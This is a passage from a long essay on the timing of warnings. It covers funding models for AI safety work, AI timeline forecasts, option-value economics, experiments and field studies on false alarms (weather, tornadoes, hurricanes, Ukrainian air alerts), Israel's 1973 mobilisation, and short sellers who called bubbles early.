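| Median date for AGI | Safety is easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 25% | 30% | 35% |
| 2040 | 18% | 12% | 8% |
| 2050 | 15% | 10% | 5% |

Actual spending was at most 3% a year. The funder should spend fastest if safety is hard and AGI is near, and slowest if safety is hard and AGI is far off. The reason for going slowly is probably that small sums achieve little at the flat start of the curve and there is time to save for the steep part.

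The exact rate matters less than it appears from the table. In most cases, the best plan gave only a 5 to 15% relative improvement in the chance of success over spending the investment returns each year. When Cook later let nearly all the inputs vary at random, the best constant rate was 4 to 6%.

A clear last-minute sign of AGI wouldn't justify holding the money back either. Cook and Corlouer modeled a case in which the funder gets a year's notice and can spend 20% of its money during that year. The notice raised the chance of success by 56%, but it also increased the best rate of spending before the notice arrived.

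The model has around 40 adjustable inputs, and Cook had thought about some of them for only five minutes. It also leaves out research paid for by anyone else, which the two consider its biggest weakness.

The model's assumption that the movement's money was growing by 20% a year proved wrong within weeks. It was based on an estimate of $32.3 billion in total wealth, of which $17 billion belonged to Sam Bankman-Fried, whose cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in November 2022. With slower growth, the model's recommended spending rate is lower, though still higher than donors' actual rate. But the collapse is also an argument against saving, because donors who wait can lose their money before the danger arrives.

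### The value of waiting to learn

Economists assign a value to being able to decide later, with better information. In 1974 Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher considered whether to clear a wild area for development. In the version in the OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a government knows what farmland would be worth but not what the forest's species are worth. If it keeps the forest, it can still clear the land should the species turn out to have little value, but if it clears the forest and they turn out to be valuable, it can't bring them back. A government that leaves the value of keeping that choice open out of its calculation will therefore clear too much forest.

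Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck made a similar argument about business investment in 1994. Suppose a firm can build a factory this year, but the price of its product may rise or fall next year. If it builds now and the price falls, it can't get its money back. It should build now only if the expected profit is larger than the value of waiting to see what the price does. *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* (Fisher, 1997) showed that the forest and factory models are mathematically equivalent. In both, waiting has value only because the decision-maker learns something in the meantime.

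Anyone facing a possible catastrophe has to weigh the forest model's reason to prevent permanent harm against the factory model's reason to delay permanent spending. Pindyck (1998) writes in *Irreversibilities and the Timing of Environmental Policy* that the two kinds of irreversibility "work in opposite directions".

A hypothetical example shows how the benefit of waiting for evidence trades off against the damage from delay. A city thinks there is an even chance that a hazard is real. A barrier would cost $100 million, which the city could not recover, and would prevent $300 million of damage if the hazard is real. Building now gains $50 million on average. If the city will know for certain next year, it can wait and build only if the hazard is real, which gains $100 million on average. But if the hazard is real and a year's delay allows $100 million of damage, waiting gains only $50 million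 on average, the same as building now. If no new evidence arrives during the year, the city gains nothing by waiting, even if the delay is harmless.

In Pindyck's own models, greater uncertainty always led to longer delay. One model calculates how much of a pollutant must build up before a government should end all emissions. If the pollutant never breaks down, the threshold is 6.7 million tons when its level fluctuates moderately at random, and 16.2 million tons when the fluctuations are four times as large. If 2% breaks down each year, the thresholds rise to 13.1 and 25.8 million tons, so permanent damage favors acting sooner.

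In Pindyck's analysis, uncertainty favors delay because adopting a policy to cut pollution commits society to all its future costs, whereas a short delay adds only a little pollution. He concedes that assuming none of those costs can be recovered may be extreme. The result also seems a poor guide to sudden dangers, where a short delay can use up the last chance to prepare.

This also supports Ord's order of work. Money, trained people and political contacts are easy to redirect, so a funder who builds them up early gives up few later choices. A specialised research programme or a detailed law is harder to redirect, so the funder has more reason to wait before committing to one, if waiting brings better information in time.

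### How the forecasts moved

Forecasters now expect advanced AI much sooner than they did in 2014. *Broad Timelines* (Ord, March 2026) reports that, within five years, the average forecast on the prediction site Metaculus fell from about 50 years away to about 5 years away. Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster known for expecting AI early, now gives a 50% chance that AI will match top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks by 2030.

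Ord's median date for "transformative" AI is 2038, with an 80% range from 3 to 100 years away. Ord defines transformative AI as AI that could take over the world if it had the wrong goals and that doubles the rate of scientific and technological progress. In an interview with Wiblin (2026) recorded in July, Ord kept the 2038 median but couldn't rule out transformative AI within nine months.

That median is close to 2040, the date experts gave for human-level AI in the survey Ord used in 2014, although the median refers to more powerful AI. Because the expected date has hardly moved, the time left has fallen by more than half.

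The odds in Cotton-Barratt's comparison have changed more. The median estimate of these odds was 0.22, which implied an 18% chance that AI would come by 2035, assuming it came within 70 years. Kokotajlo currently forecasts a 76% chance by January 2037, though the definitions differ, so the two figures are only roughly comparable. The growth model favored putting off specific research, but it would have favored early work if the 18% estimate had been above 25%, so a fairly small error in the forecast could have reversed the result.

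The first decade of general work wasn't necessarily wasted. Ord recalls meeting Allan Dafoe about ten years ago, when Dafoe was trying to found the field of AI governance, which now has hundreds of practitioners. The change in forecasts would most affect people who treated 2040 as a deadline and planned to start specific research in the 2030s. On Kokotajlo's forecast, they have about an even chance of starting too late.

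In *Broad Timelines*, Ord advises planning for the whole range of credible dates. Waiting for experts to agree won't help, because the uncertainty will probably last until the events arrive. If so, delay is worth much less than it is in the forest and factory models. Ord compares officials who pick whichever date suits them to a mayor who hears that the nearby volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year and acts as if it won't.

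Planning only for an early date would also be a mistake. A book takes about five years to have an effect, and Ord sees a one-in-five chance of transformative AI in that time, so a book project keeps about 80% of the value it would otherwise have. Before writing *The Precipice*, a book about existential risks, Ord worried that AI was already too close. There turned out to be enough time, and Ord now counts the book among the best things they have done.

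People who talk only about early dates may also lose their audience. Ord observes that most people take a named year as "the moment they are allowed to start complaining" that nothing has happened. If transformative AI takes until 2035, those who warned about it may have lost much of their influence by then. Ord therefore suggests being less willing to say things that would look discredited if AI arrives late.

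### Which dates to plan for

Many people who work on AI risk still plan for the earliest dates, because they think few others are preparing for them and the danger is greater if AI arrives quickly. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) questions whether this is always best. Leverage here means how much good an effort would do if a given scenario came true, regardless of how likely it is. The paper compares scenarios in which AI takes over all AI research and development by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045.

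More time allows a movement to grow. Forethought estimates that the effective altruism community has grown by 10 to 25% a year, and at that pace its resources would multiply two- to sixfold between 2027 and 2035. But governments and other donors would also have more time to take up the problem, so each contribution from the movement would matter less.

The value of preventing an AI takeover also depends on how well things go afterwards. Forethought estimates that the future would be worth 30 to 50% more in the 2035 scenario than in the 2027 one, mainly because a small group would be less likely to seize power. The future in the 2035 scenario would also be worth 55 to 90% more than in the 2045 one, mainly because authoritarian governments would probably have more influence by 2045. If a researcher could reduce the risk of takeover by one percentage point in the 2035 scenario, they would have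 to reduce it by more than about 1.3 to 1.5 points in the 2027 scenario to do more good there.

Forethought thinks experienced researchers and policymakers who can start at once may well pass that test. Funders probably don't, because it is hard to spend tens of billions of dollars usefully without time to train people or set up organisations. They should therefore plan more for dates around 2035. Work on making the future better, assuming humanity avoids a takeover, probably has the most leverage if AI is more than ten years away.

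Forethought calls this a rough research note, and its figures for the value of the future are guesses about politics decades ahead. The reasoning about money is easier to check because we can observe how quickly organisations hire and train people. The leverage in each scenario also has to be multiplied by that scenario's probability, so someone nearly certain that AI will arrive by 2030 should still plan mostly for that scenario.

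In the interview with Wiblin, Ord recommended that people specialise, with some preparing for AI next year and others for AI after 2040. Each person can then commit to one date without everyone choosing the same one.

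## Laboratory experiments on false alarms

How much trust people lose by warning too early depends on how strongly their audience reacts to false alarms. The models of warning thresholds need a value for this reaction, but it is hard to measure in the field. In *False and missed alarms in seasonal forecasts affect individual adaptation choices* (2024), Hembach-Stunden, Vorlaufer and Engel point out that places with many false alarms probably also differ in wealth, background risk and attitudes to risk, any of which could explain why people there ignore a warning. In a laboratory, experimenters can randomly vary how many false alarms similar people receive and so test whether the alarms themselves change behaviour.

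### Cancelled electric shocks

In the best-known early work, the psychologist Shlomo Breznitz threatened people with a painful electric shock and then cancelled it (*Cry Wolf*, 1984). According to Nautilus' *Crying Wolf in an Age of Alarms*, every false alarm made the warnings less credible. Breznitz also varied the pacing of the warnings, the probability of the threat and people's chances to protect themselves, and tried to restore credibility by explaining why the alarms had been false.

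Fear is an imperfect measure of belief, though. In 1971 Hess and Breznitz had 96 people wait six minutes for a shock they couldn't avoid, and used their heart rates to measure fear. Half also did another stressful task, which ended 30 seconds before the shock was due, and their heart rates showed less fear. Both groups faced the same threat, so people can become calmer while still believing a warning. Later experimenters mostly looked at what people did with money.

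### Salting icy roads

LeClerc and Joslyn (2015), in *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making*, tested whether people are more likely to follow advice that produces fewer false alarms. LeClerc (2014), in *Communicating Weather and Climate Uncertainty*, gives the details. Students at the University of Washington managed a road company for 60 imaginary winter nights, and the researchers analysed the decisions of 354 of them. Salting the roads cost $1,000 in play money. Not salting them cost $5,000 if the temperature fell to freezing, so the cost-loss rule favoured salting whenever the chance of a freeze was at least 20%.

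A control group saw only a forecast temperature. The other students also got computer advice to salt when the chance of a freeze reached 10%, 20%, 30% or 40%, depending on their group. Half of these students also saw the probability. LeClerc scored compliance by comparing how often students did what the computer advised with how often the control group did the same. A score of 1.00 means the advice made no difference.

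| Warning threshold | False-alarm ratio | Freezes missed, out of 18 | Compliance, advice only | Compliance, advice and probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 68% | 0 | 1.05 | 1.06 |
| 20% | 64% | 2 | 1.11 | 1.20 |
| 30% | 60% | 6 | 1.10 | 1.23 |
| 40% | 53% | 11 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

Too many false alarms made the advice useless. If students had always followed the computer with the 10% threshold, their expected cost would have averaged $963 a night. Students who got only this advice averaged $1,084, the same as the control group.

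Raising the threshold from 20% to 30% made no statistically significant difference to trust, compliance or the quality of decisions. Adding the probability to the 20% advice, however, raised compliance by about 0.6 standard deviations and cut the expected cost from $1,050 a night to $991, an improvement of about 0.9 standard deviations. (Psychologists usually call an effect of 0.2 small and one of 0.8 large.) Following the advice every time would have cut the cost to $920. Advice alone achieved about a fifth of the possible saving, and advice with a probability achieved more than half.

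Showing students the probability probably helped because it told them how strong each warning was. The computer with the 20% threshold gave the same advice when the chance of a freeze was 21% as when it was 51%. A student who salted and then saw a mild night could easily conclude that the computer was wrong, whereas a mild night is no surprise after a forecast of 25%. LeClerc describes two other benefits of giving a probability, neither of which comes from raising the threshold. People already know forecasts are uncertain, so a forecaster who admits it may seem more honest, and a probability lets people apply their own tolerance for risk.

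The experiment is weaker evidence that cutting false alarms doesn't work. Raising the threshold from 20% to 30% lowered the false-alarm ratio only from 64% to 60%, because the chance of a freeze never exceeded 51%. Roulston and Smith's compliance model also predicts little benefit when confident forecasts are rare. With about 37 students in each group, the test had only about a one-in-seven chance of detecting an effect of 0.2 standard deviations.

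Students' stated trust poorly predicted what they did. Those who saw probabilities and got advice at the 40% threshold reported the most trust of any group, 2.94 on a scale from 1 to 6, but the advice had no effect on their compliance. Researchers who ask people only whether they trust a forecaster could miss this difference between trust and behavior.

Giving people a probability can also make them less cautious when a danger is unlikely but still worth guarding against. In an earlier version of the game, salting was worthwhile when the chance of a freeze was at least 17%. When the chance was between 17% and 23%, students who saw the probability salted less often than those who saw only a temperature. LeClerc then gave students both the probability and explicit advice, and they wrongly withheld salt no more often than the control group did. Someone warning of a 5% chance of disaster may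 need to say what people should do, because the number alone can sound reassuring.

### Flat advice and the default choice

*Cry Wolf or Equivocate?* (Bolton and Katok, 2018) used a simpler game to compare probabilities with recommendations. Its 240 student players each played 100 rounds and earned about $17 on average. In every round, a player could pay for protection or risk losing 100 tokens. Protection cost 25 tokens for half the players and 75 for the rest. Players knew that the chance of a loss averaged 50%, but it changed from round to round. Each group saw either the probability for that round, a recommendation to "take the cost" or "take the risk", both, or neither.

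The "status quo" action is the best choice for someone who knows only the 50% average. The expected loss is 50 tokens, so it makes sense to buy protection at 25 tokens and go without it at 75. The "siren" action is the opposite choice, which is best only when the forecast for that round justifies it. Siren advice is therefore a call to buy protection when it costs 75 tokens, but an all-clear when it costs 25.

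This is how often players made the best choice:

| Information shown | Siren best, cost 25 | Siren best, cost 75 | Status quo best, cost 25 | Status quo best, cost 75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 28% | 22% | 70% | 77% |
| Recommendation | 68% | 62% | 87% | 86% |
| Probability | 94% | 88% | 78% | 81% |
| Both | 91% | 82% | 83% | 83% |

Flat recommendations were best at keeping players with the status quo, but probabilities were much better at getting them to abandon it. Bolton and Katok attribute the second result to the cry-wolf effect. They counted a false alarm whenever the action recommended or implied by the probability turned out to be wrong. Their estimates imply that, other things equal, each earlier false alarm reduced a player's odds of following siren advice by about 5% for those who saw probabilities and about 9% for those who saw only recommendations. After ten false alarms,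 the odds would be roughly 40% lower with probabilities and 60% lower without them.

False alarms didn't reduce compliance with advice to take the status quo action. Players who stop believing the forecasts choose as they would without them, which usually means taking the status quo action, so lost trust reduces compliance only when the advice is to do something else. Flat recommendations lose more trust because they sound certain, so players have less reason to excuse a wrong one.

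Bolton and Katok considered whether players were just more cautious than the recommendations assumed. If so, players given flat recommendations should have been less willing to take a recommended risk than those given probabilities, regardless of the cost of protection. They were less willing when protection cost 25 tokens but slightly more willing when it cost 75, so caution can't explain the whole pattern.

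In a second study with 118 players, Bolton and Katok explained to some of them how they had calculated the recommendations. The explanation didn't significantly improve compliance with siren advice, but showing the probability did. LeClerc also found that reading the reasoning behind the road-salting advice didn't make students trust it more. Forecasters who want people to keep heeding them after false alarms apparently need to attach a probability to each warning, because a general explanation of the method isn't a substitute.

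Most warnings about unfamiliar dangers are calls to act differently than one otherwise would, so they are siren advice, the kind that false alarms undermined in this game.

### False alarms and missed alarms

Hembach-Stunden and colleagues tested false alarms and missed alarms separately, on 2,000 people in the UK. Each person played ten seasons, starting each one with 500 points that they would lose if the weather turned extreme. They saw the probability of extreme weather, with a warning if it was 60% or more, and then stated the most they would pay for full protection.

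For the first nine seasons, one group saw accurate probabilities and had false alarms in 13% of seasons and missed alarms in another 13%. A second group had false alarms in 48% of seasons, and a third had missed alarms in 47%. In the tenth season everybody saw an accurate forecast, so the groups differed only in their past experience. These are the average amounts they were willing to pay in that season:

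| Forecasts in the first nine seasons | After a warning | With no warning |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 330 points | 170 points |
| Many false alarms | 305 points | 170 points |
| Many missed alarms | 349 points | 202 points |

False alarms reduced what people would pay for protection after a warning by 0.20 standard deviations, or about 8%. This cry-wolf effect is small considering how bad the forecasts were. Extreme weather had followed about 75% of warnings in the accurate group and only 42% in the group with many false alarms. Based on that experience alone, protection after a warning was worth about 370 points on average to the first group and 210 to the second. People reduced what they would pay by far less than this, perhaps because they had seen only seven or eight warnings and each one came with a probability.

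Missed alarms made people spend more, by 0.23 standard deviations when there was no warning and by 0.15 when there was one. The researchers had expected missed alarms to make people trust warnings less, as in the flood model of Sawada and colleagues. Instead, people may have concluded that the forecasts generally understated the danger. A forecaster who stays silent to avoid false alarms may therefore leave people better prepared next time, but only after they have suffered a disaster without warning.

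False alarms in the first three seasons reduced payments in the tenth about as much as more recent ones did. When there was no warning, recent missed alarms had more influence than old ones. LeClerc reports a similar result from a road-salting experiment, in which students who began with poor forecasts didn't regain trust when the forecasts improved. This is discouraging for anyone whose early warnings fail, but the ten seasons took about ten minutes to play, so the experiment doesn't show whether people still hold a false alarm against a forecaster ten years later.

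The probability in the current forecast generally affected payments more than past errors did. People who had experienced many false alarms still paid more when the stated risk was higher, and the increase was about as large as in the group that had received accurate forecasts.

### Changing a forecast

Forecasters who learn that a warning was mistaken can correct it before the event, but they may worry that changing their minds will make them look unreliable. In October 2016, forecasters in Washington State warned on a Wednesday of destructive winds that Saturday. By late Friday the danger was clearly shrinking, but they didn't immediately downgrade the public forecast. Saturday was windy but not extreme, and critics called the forecast a gross exaggeration.

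In *The Impact of Weather Forecast Inconsistency on User Trust*, Burgeno and Joslyn (2020) compared how much trust falls when a forecast changes with how much it falls when a forecast is wrong. In three experiments with 683 students in total, each student saw Monday and Tuesday forecasts of Wednesday's snow and advised schools to close if they expected six inches or more. The students then learned how much snow had fallen and rated their trust in the forecasts from 1 to 6.

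Changing the forecast reduced trust by 0.24, 0.34 and 0.61 standard deviations in the three experiments, and being wrong reduced it by 0.79, 0.69 and 0.79. Changes reduced trust most in the third experiment, where every change crossed the six-inch line and so reversed the advice about closing. Forecasters often have to choose between changing to a correct forecast and keeping a wrong one. Students trusted the changed, correct forecasts more than the unchanged, wrong ones, by 3.25 to 2.96 in the first experiment and 3.29 to 3.10 in the second. In the third, the difference was 3.21 to 3.11, which could easily be due to chance.

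These experiments used small, carefully matched changes. In *The Impact of Forecast Inconsistency and Probabilistic Forecasts on Users’ Trust*, Burgeno and Joslyn (2023) repeated the task with 398 students and 130 sets of forecasts based on a real snowstorm. This time, trust rose slightly when a forecast changed. Each inch of change lowered the odds of a lower trust rating by about 7%, while each inch of error raised them by 15%. Adding probabilities to the forecasts reduced the loss of trust from errors. Burgeno and Joslyn suggest that changes may have helped by alerting students to the uncertainty.

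Disagreement between forecasters may be fairly harmless too. *The Effect of Forecast Inconsistency and Explicit Uncertainty Estimates on Trust* (Burgeno, 2022) describes an experiment in which students saw two forecasters' predictions for the same storm. Disagreement didn't significantly reduce trust. Students roughly averaged the predictions and made more cautious decisions.

These results support revising a predicted date as soon as the evidence changes. A forecaster who predicted a disaster by 2030 but in 2028 comes to expect it by 2035 would do better to say so then than to wait until after 2030, when the original forecast will also have proved wrong.

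Public warnings about a one-off danger are a harder case, however. The students learned within minutes whether the snow had come, and could judge the forecasts over many storms. They were rating the quality of the information and had no reason to suspect the forecaster's motives, and no rival commentator reminded them of earlier forecasts. A forecaster who moves a date by five years may face opponents who keep quoting the old date, and the audience has to wait years to find out whether the new one is better.

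## How people responded to false alarms about storms and war

People in tornado-prone areas, unlike students in a laboratory, live with real warnings for decades, and a wrong decision can kill them. About three in four tornado warnings are false alarms, but the share varies from place to place, so researchers can check whether people respond less where false alarms are more common.

### Tornado deaths and sheltering

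Simmons and Sutter (2009), in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, compared American tornadoes from 1986 to 2004 that struck areas with different false-alarm ratios. Other things being equal, tornadoes killed 12 to 29% more people and injured 14 to 32% more where the ratio was one standard deviation higher. The ranges reflect the different areas and periods they used to calculate the ratio. They estimated that a fall in the national ratio during those years reduced deaths by 4 to 11%.

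These effects are large, but Simmons and Sutter counted casualties and couldn't tell whether anyone had ignored a warning. Weaker houses or fewer basements in areas with many false alarms could also explain some of the extra deaths.

For *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect* (2015), Trainor, Nagele and colleagues telephoned residents of 17 counties between 2008 and 2010, within about a month of a tornado or a tornado warning, and asked them what they had done. They completed 804 interviews. People in counties with higher false-alarm ratios were less likely to have protected themselves. The researchers estimated that a ratio ten percentage points higher was associated with 18% lower odds of taking any action, and 39% lower odds of sheltering rather than doing nothing.

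This evidence is weaker than it sounds. Everyone in a county had the same false-alarm ratio, so the study compares just 17 places, which may differ in other ways. Only 11% of the households in the sample responded.

Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019), in *Cry Wolf Effect?*, found no such effect in four online surveys of 4,162 adults in the southeastern United States, where most American tornado deaths occur. They matched each person to the false-alarm ratio in their county over the previous five years, which averaged about 87%. Neither that ratio nor the number of warnings predicted whether people said they had taken protective action after a tornado alert.

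People were slightly more likely to say they had acted if they thought false alarms were more common, and also if they thought alerts were more accurate. This may be because people who take tornadoes seriously pay more attention to both false and accurate warnings. About 58% agreed that false alarms made them more likely to listen to future warnings and follow directions, while 44% agreed that false alarms made them more critical. Respondents mostly recalled feeling relieved and grateful when no tornado came, and no angrier than during the warning.

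### Why the tornado studies disagree

In a large regional survey, Ripberger, Silva and colleagues (*False Alarms and Missed Events*, 2015) found that people who thought the warning system made more errors trusted the National Weather Service less. Those with less trust were less likely to choose protective action when given a hypothetical warning.

The four studies measured quite different things:

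| Study | Measure of false alarms | Measure of response | Cry-wolf effect? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simmons and Sutter | Actual ratio in the area | Deaths and injuries | Yes, large |
| Trainor and colleagues | Actual county ratio | Action recalled within about a month | Yes |
| Trainor and colleagues | Perceived frequency | Action recalled within about a month | No |
| Ripberger and colleagues | Perceived errors, including missed tornadoes | Choice in a hypothetical warning | Yes, through lower trust |
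| Lim and colleagues | Actual county ratio | Recalled action | No |
| Lim and colleagues | Perceived ratio | Recalled action | No, slightly the reverse |

People tend to underestimate how often warnings are false. In the survey by Lim and colleagues, the average guess was 39%, less than half the true figure. About 65% of the people Trainor and colleagues interviewed rated the frequency of false alarms in their area at 1 or 2 on a scale from 1 to 10, although in most of those areas more than half of the warnings were false.

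Trainor's interviewees also disagreed about what a false alarm is. About 41% described an event that didn't happen as predicted, 35% described a warning given without good reason, and 7% described a test or a faulty siren. A question about false alarms therefore partly measures what people think of forecasters. People who already distrust forecasters may remember more forecasting errors, so the link Ripberger and colleagues found could run in both directions.

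People's answers can also differ from their behaviour. Choosing to shelter from a hypothetical tornado takes no effort, and people asked about an old warning may misremember what they did. Death records avoid both problems, so Simmons and Sutter's result is the best evidence that false alarms do harm, although such records give the least information about how the harm happens.

Regional differences may explain some of the disagreement. About 30% of Lim's participants lived in counties where every warning in the five years had been a false alarm, so there were few places with low false-alarm ratios to compare them with. The average county had only about 13 warnings in that time, so one tornado could change its ratio by about eight percentage points, and that much noise makes a real effect easy to miss.

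Still, the surveys count against an effect as large as the one Trainor found. At the pessimistic end of Lim's margins of error, a false-alarm ratio ten points higher would lower the odds of acting by about 3% in one pair of surveys and 6% in the other, compared with Trainor's 18%. Tornado false alarms probably do make people somewhat less likely to shelter, but nobody has measured the effect well enough for use in models of warning thresholds.

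### What fewer false alarms cost

Lim and colleagues advise forecasters who are unsure about a tornado warning to issue it. Simmons and Sutter, however, found that false alarms and lead times had effects of about the same size on casualties. They inferred that the weather service couldn't save lives by accepting more false alarms in order to detect more tornadoes, or by detecting fewer tornadoes in order to reduce false alarms.

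American forecasters have tried to reduce false alarms. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice*, the share of tornado warnings that were false alarms fell from 73% in 2011 to 70% in 2015, while the share of tornadoes that forecasters detected fell from 75% to 58%. If each detected tornado had one warning, then for every 100 tornadoes there were about 67 fewer false alarms and 17 more tornadoes without a warning, or roughly four fewer false alarms for each additional miss. That could be a reasonable trade if the missed tornadoes were mostly weak, as one county emergency manager suggested, but a bad one if they were violent.

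Warning a smaller area is a better option, because fewer people lose time to each false alarm and forecasters don't have to wait for stronger evidence. *The Time Cost of Tornado Warnings and the Savings with Storm-Based Warnings* estimates that Americans spent 234 million person-hours a year under tornado warnings between 1996 and 2004, worth $2.7 billion. Forecasters were warning whole counties, even though most of each county was a safe distance from the storm. In October 2007 they began drawing warnings around the storm instead, which researchers expected to shrink the warned area by 70 to 75%.

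A tornado warning can also come too early. Casualty records suggest that lead times of up to about 15 minutes save lives, but longer ones are associated with more deaths than no warning. If the tornado doesn't appear soon, people may decide the warning was false and leave shelter just before it arrives.

### Hurricane evacuations

In 1996 the governor of South Carolina ordered almost identical evacuations for Hurricanes Bertha and Fran, and both storms came ashore in North Carolina instead. For *Crying Wolf: Repeat Response to Hurricane Evacuation Warnings*, Dow and Cutter (1998) interviewed residents of Hilton Head and Myrtle Beach less than two weeks after Fran. Of those residents, 42% had left for Bertha and 60% for Fran. The share rose even though evacuating a coast costs far more than sheltering in a basement, which might make people less forgiving of a false alarm.

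Fran was the stronger storm, so more people might have left if Bertha had never happened. But one unnecessary evacuation didn't make people stop responding. About three quarters made the same choice for both storms. When asked about the next hurricane, 21% said they would stay, and only a few of those blamed earlier false alarms. Most thought their homes were safe, and 81% of them had stayed for both Bertha and Fran.

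Dow and Cutter concluded that officials had lost a lot of credibility. Only 6 to 8% of residents named the governor's office as their most reliable source, compared with 15 to 18% for the Weather Channel. Almost half said that their next decision would depend on circumstances such as the storm's strength and path, but under 2% of that group mentioned official orders. Because Dow and Cutter had no interviews from before Bertha, they couldn't measure how much of the loss in credibility came from the false alarms.

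People can therefore stay worried about a danger but stop listening to a particular person who warns them about it. In this case, they could watch the storm on television and judge the danger for themselves. That is much harder with an unfamiliar danger, where the people giving the warning may be the only ones studying it.

More evacuations may have a larger effect. Claims Journal's *Southeast Officials Worry About Storm Evacuation Fatigue* (2019) reported that Hurricane Dorian in 2019 was the fourth storm some residents of the southeastern coast had fled in four years. On the evening Dorian reached the Myrtle Beach area, a local official estimated that 15 to 40% of people in the evacuation zones had left, according to SCETV's *Complacency isn't only reason people don't evacuate hurricanes*. This is lower than the 60% for Fran, but the storms and counting methods differed, so the comparison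 is weak evidence of fatigue.

### Air alerts in Ukraine

The best data on real behaviour come from the war in Ukraine. In *Public response to government alerts saves lives during Russian invasion of Ukraine*, Van Dijcke, Wright and Polyak (2023) used location data from 17 million mobile devices to track how people moved after more than 3,000 air alerts between March and September 2022. People moved quickly after alerts in the first months, but their response was much weaker by late summer.

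Van Dijcke and colleagues found that the response to alerts declined about as much in places that had recently had many false alarms as in places that had had few. This is evidence against the explanation that people had learned which alerts to ignore. A switch to sheltering in basements or behind two walls at home doesn't seem to explain the decline either. Phones showed less downward movement than before, and the response fell just as much among people who were away from home.

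The response fell further where people had spent more of the previous three weeks under alert. Van Dijcke and colleagues call this "alert fatigue". It differs from the cry-wolf effect because people can grow tired of warnings without thinking they are false. By June 2026, few people in Kharkiv or Kyiv reacted to the sirens, according to BB.lv's *In Ukraine, mobile alerts are rarely used* (2026), even though Russian strikes were still killing people. Residents said it was impossible to live in constant fear for years.

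The researchers estimate that people's responses to alerts prevented civilian casualties equal to 35 to 45% of those recorded. Without this fatigue, if people had kept responding as they did at first, another 8 to 15% of the recorded casualties could have been avoided. These estimates rely on the link between movement and casualties early in the war, which may have changed later.

Fatigue is a serious problem for anyone whose warning is right but years early. Repeating the warning keeps it in people's minds but may wear them out, and better accuracy alone won't fix that. In Ukraine, occasional, more specific messages helped. On days when the government also announced credible intelligence of a planned Russian operation, people responded to alerts about 50% more strongly than they did on other days in the same period.

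### Explaining a false alarm

In *False Alarms and Near Misses*, a briefing note from University College London, Mackie (2023) advises agencies to explain each false alarm. Mackie argues that people who understand why an alarm was false will usually respond just as well to the next one, although repeated false alarms are a harder problem.

This is plausible, but there is little evidence for it. The briefing note contains no new data, and in the laboratory, telling people how a forecaster produced the advice did little to increase compliance. Explaining why a particular storm weakened might work better than describing the method in general. American tornado warnings aren't a good test, because when Trainor and colleagues wrote, the weather service had no regular way to tell the public that a warning had been false or why. Over a third of their interviewees thought of a false alarm as an unjustified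 warning, and some said the forecasters had lied. An explanation might have helped those people at least.

### Israel's false alarm of 1973

Studies of storms show how patient ordinary people are with false alarms when warnings are frequent, come from a familiar agency, and usually take up a few minutes or days of their time. These studies can't show how a government will react to a false alarm about a rare catastrophe. A government may get only one or two such warnings in a decade, and acting on them is expensive. It also hears from advisers who disagree with one another, whereas people in Alabama had no rival weather service telling them not to take shelter.

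In spring 1973, Israeli intelligence received reports that Egypt planned to attack in May. Eli Zeira, the head of military intelligence, thought war was unlikely because he believed that Egypt wouldn't fight until it had aircraft and missiles able to strike deep inside Israel, and that Syria wouldn't fight without Egypt. David Elazar, the army's chief of staff, wanted to prepare anyway, and the government agreed. During the "Blue-White" alert, the army partly mobilised, formed new units ahead of schedule and moved equipment closer to the fronts. No attack came, and the alert ended in August.

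Anwar Sadat, Egypt's president, later wrote that Moshe Dayan, the Israeli defence minister, had complained of mobilising twice that year at a cost of $10 million each time. Other estimates are higher. The alert also changed the standing of the people involved, because Zeira had been right and those who worried had apparently been wrong.

In early October, Egyptian and Syrian forces massed again, and Egypt called its movements an exercise. Zeira again thought war unlikely. On 5 October Elazar put the standing army on its highest alert. Reserves made up most of the army, but the government didn't order a general call-up until the next morning. Egypt and Syria attacked that afternoon. More than 2,500 Israeli soldiers died in the war.

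A false alarm can increase trust in the doubters even if everyone reasons well. Suppose a government trusts two advisers equally. One puts the chance of war at 50% and the other at 5%, so the government's own estimate is about 28%. This is above its 25% threshold for mobilising, so it mobilises. No war comes, which was nearly twice as likely if the doubter was right, so the government's trust in the doubter rises from 50% to about 66%. When the same threat returns and both advisers repeat their figures, the government's estimate is only about 21%, and it does not mobilise.

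If the government made a mistake, it was to treat the quiet spring as support for Zeira's whole theory that Egypt would stay out of a war until it had better weapons. The absence of an attack in May fitted that theory, but it was equally consistent with Egypt being willing to fight and needing a few more months.

Historians disagree about how much the Blue-White alert contributed to the October failure. In Sadat's account, Dayan said that after two mobilisations he hadn't taken the third threat seriously. The story flatters Sadat and gives Dayan an excuse, so it isn't ideal evidence. Zeira had held the same theory before the spring and would probably have given the same advice in October without any false alarm. The alert helps explain the failure only if it made others, who had overruled Zeira in the spring, less willing to do so again.

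Israeli leaders had other reasons to hesitate, including the cover story about an exercise and a fear that mobilising would make Israel look like the aggressor. The historian Uri Bar-Joseph puts much of the blame on Zeira for letting his superiors believe that special listening devices in Egypt were on and had picked up nothing. Blue-White may even have helped Israel in October, because it got some of the new units and equipment ready sooner.

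The spring warning may not have been a false alarm in the ordinary sense. Sadat later described the threat in May as a deliberate deception, but some historians think Egypt seriously considered attacking then and postponed the attack. If they are right, the warning was about five months early, and Zeira gained credit from a delay that his theory hadn't predicted.

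## Investors who called financial bubbles too early

Nobody can measure how much standing the Israelis who feared war in spring 1973 lost when no attack came, but the cost of a mistimed warning is easier to measure in financial markets. An investor who bets on a crash too soon loses money at known prices, and the accounts show how much impatient clients withdraw. Most of the bets in this section were against bubbles, in which prices rise far above what the assets' plausible earnings would justify.

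### How a short seller can be right and still lose

An investor who expects a share's price to fall can sell it short by borrowing the share, selling it, and buying it back later to return to the lender. The short seller keeps the difference if the price has fallen and pays it if the price has risen. The potential loss is unlimited because there is no limit to how high the price can rise.

Suppose a fund with $100 of capital shorts $100 of shares. It holds $200 in cash and owes shares worth $100. The price rises 80%, then falls to half its starting level. If the fund holds on throughout, it makes $50, because the shares it owes are then worth only $50. But at the peak it owes shares worth $180 and has only $20 of its own money left.

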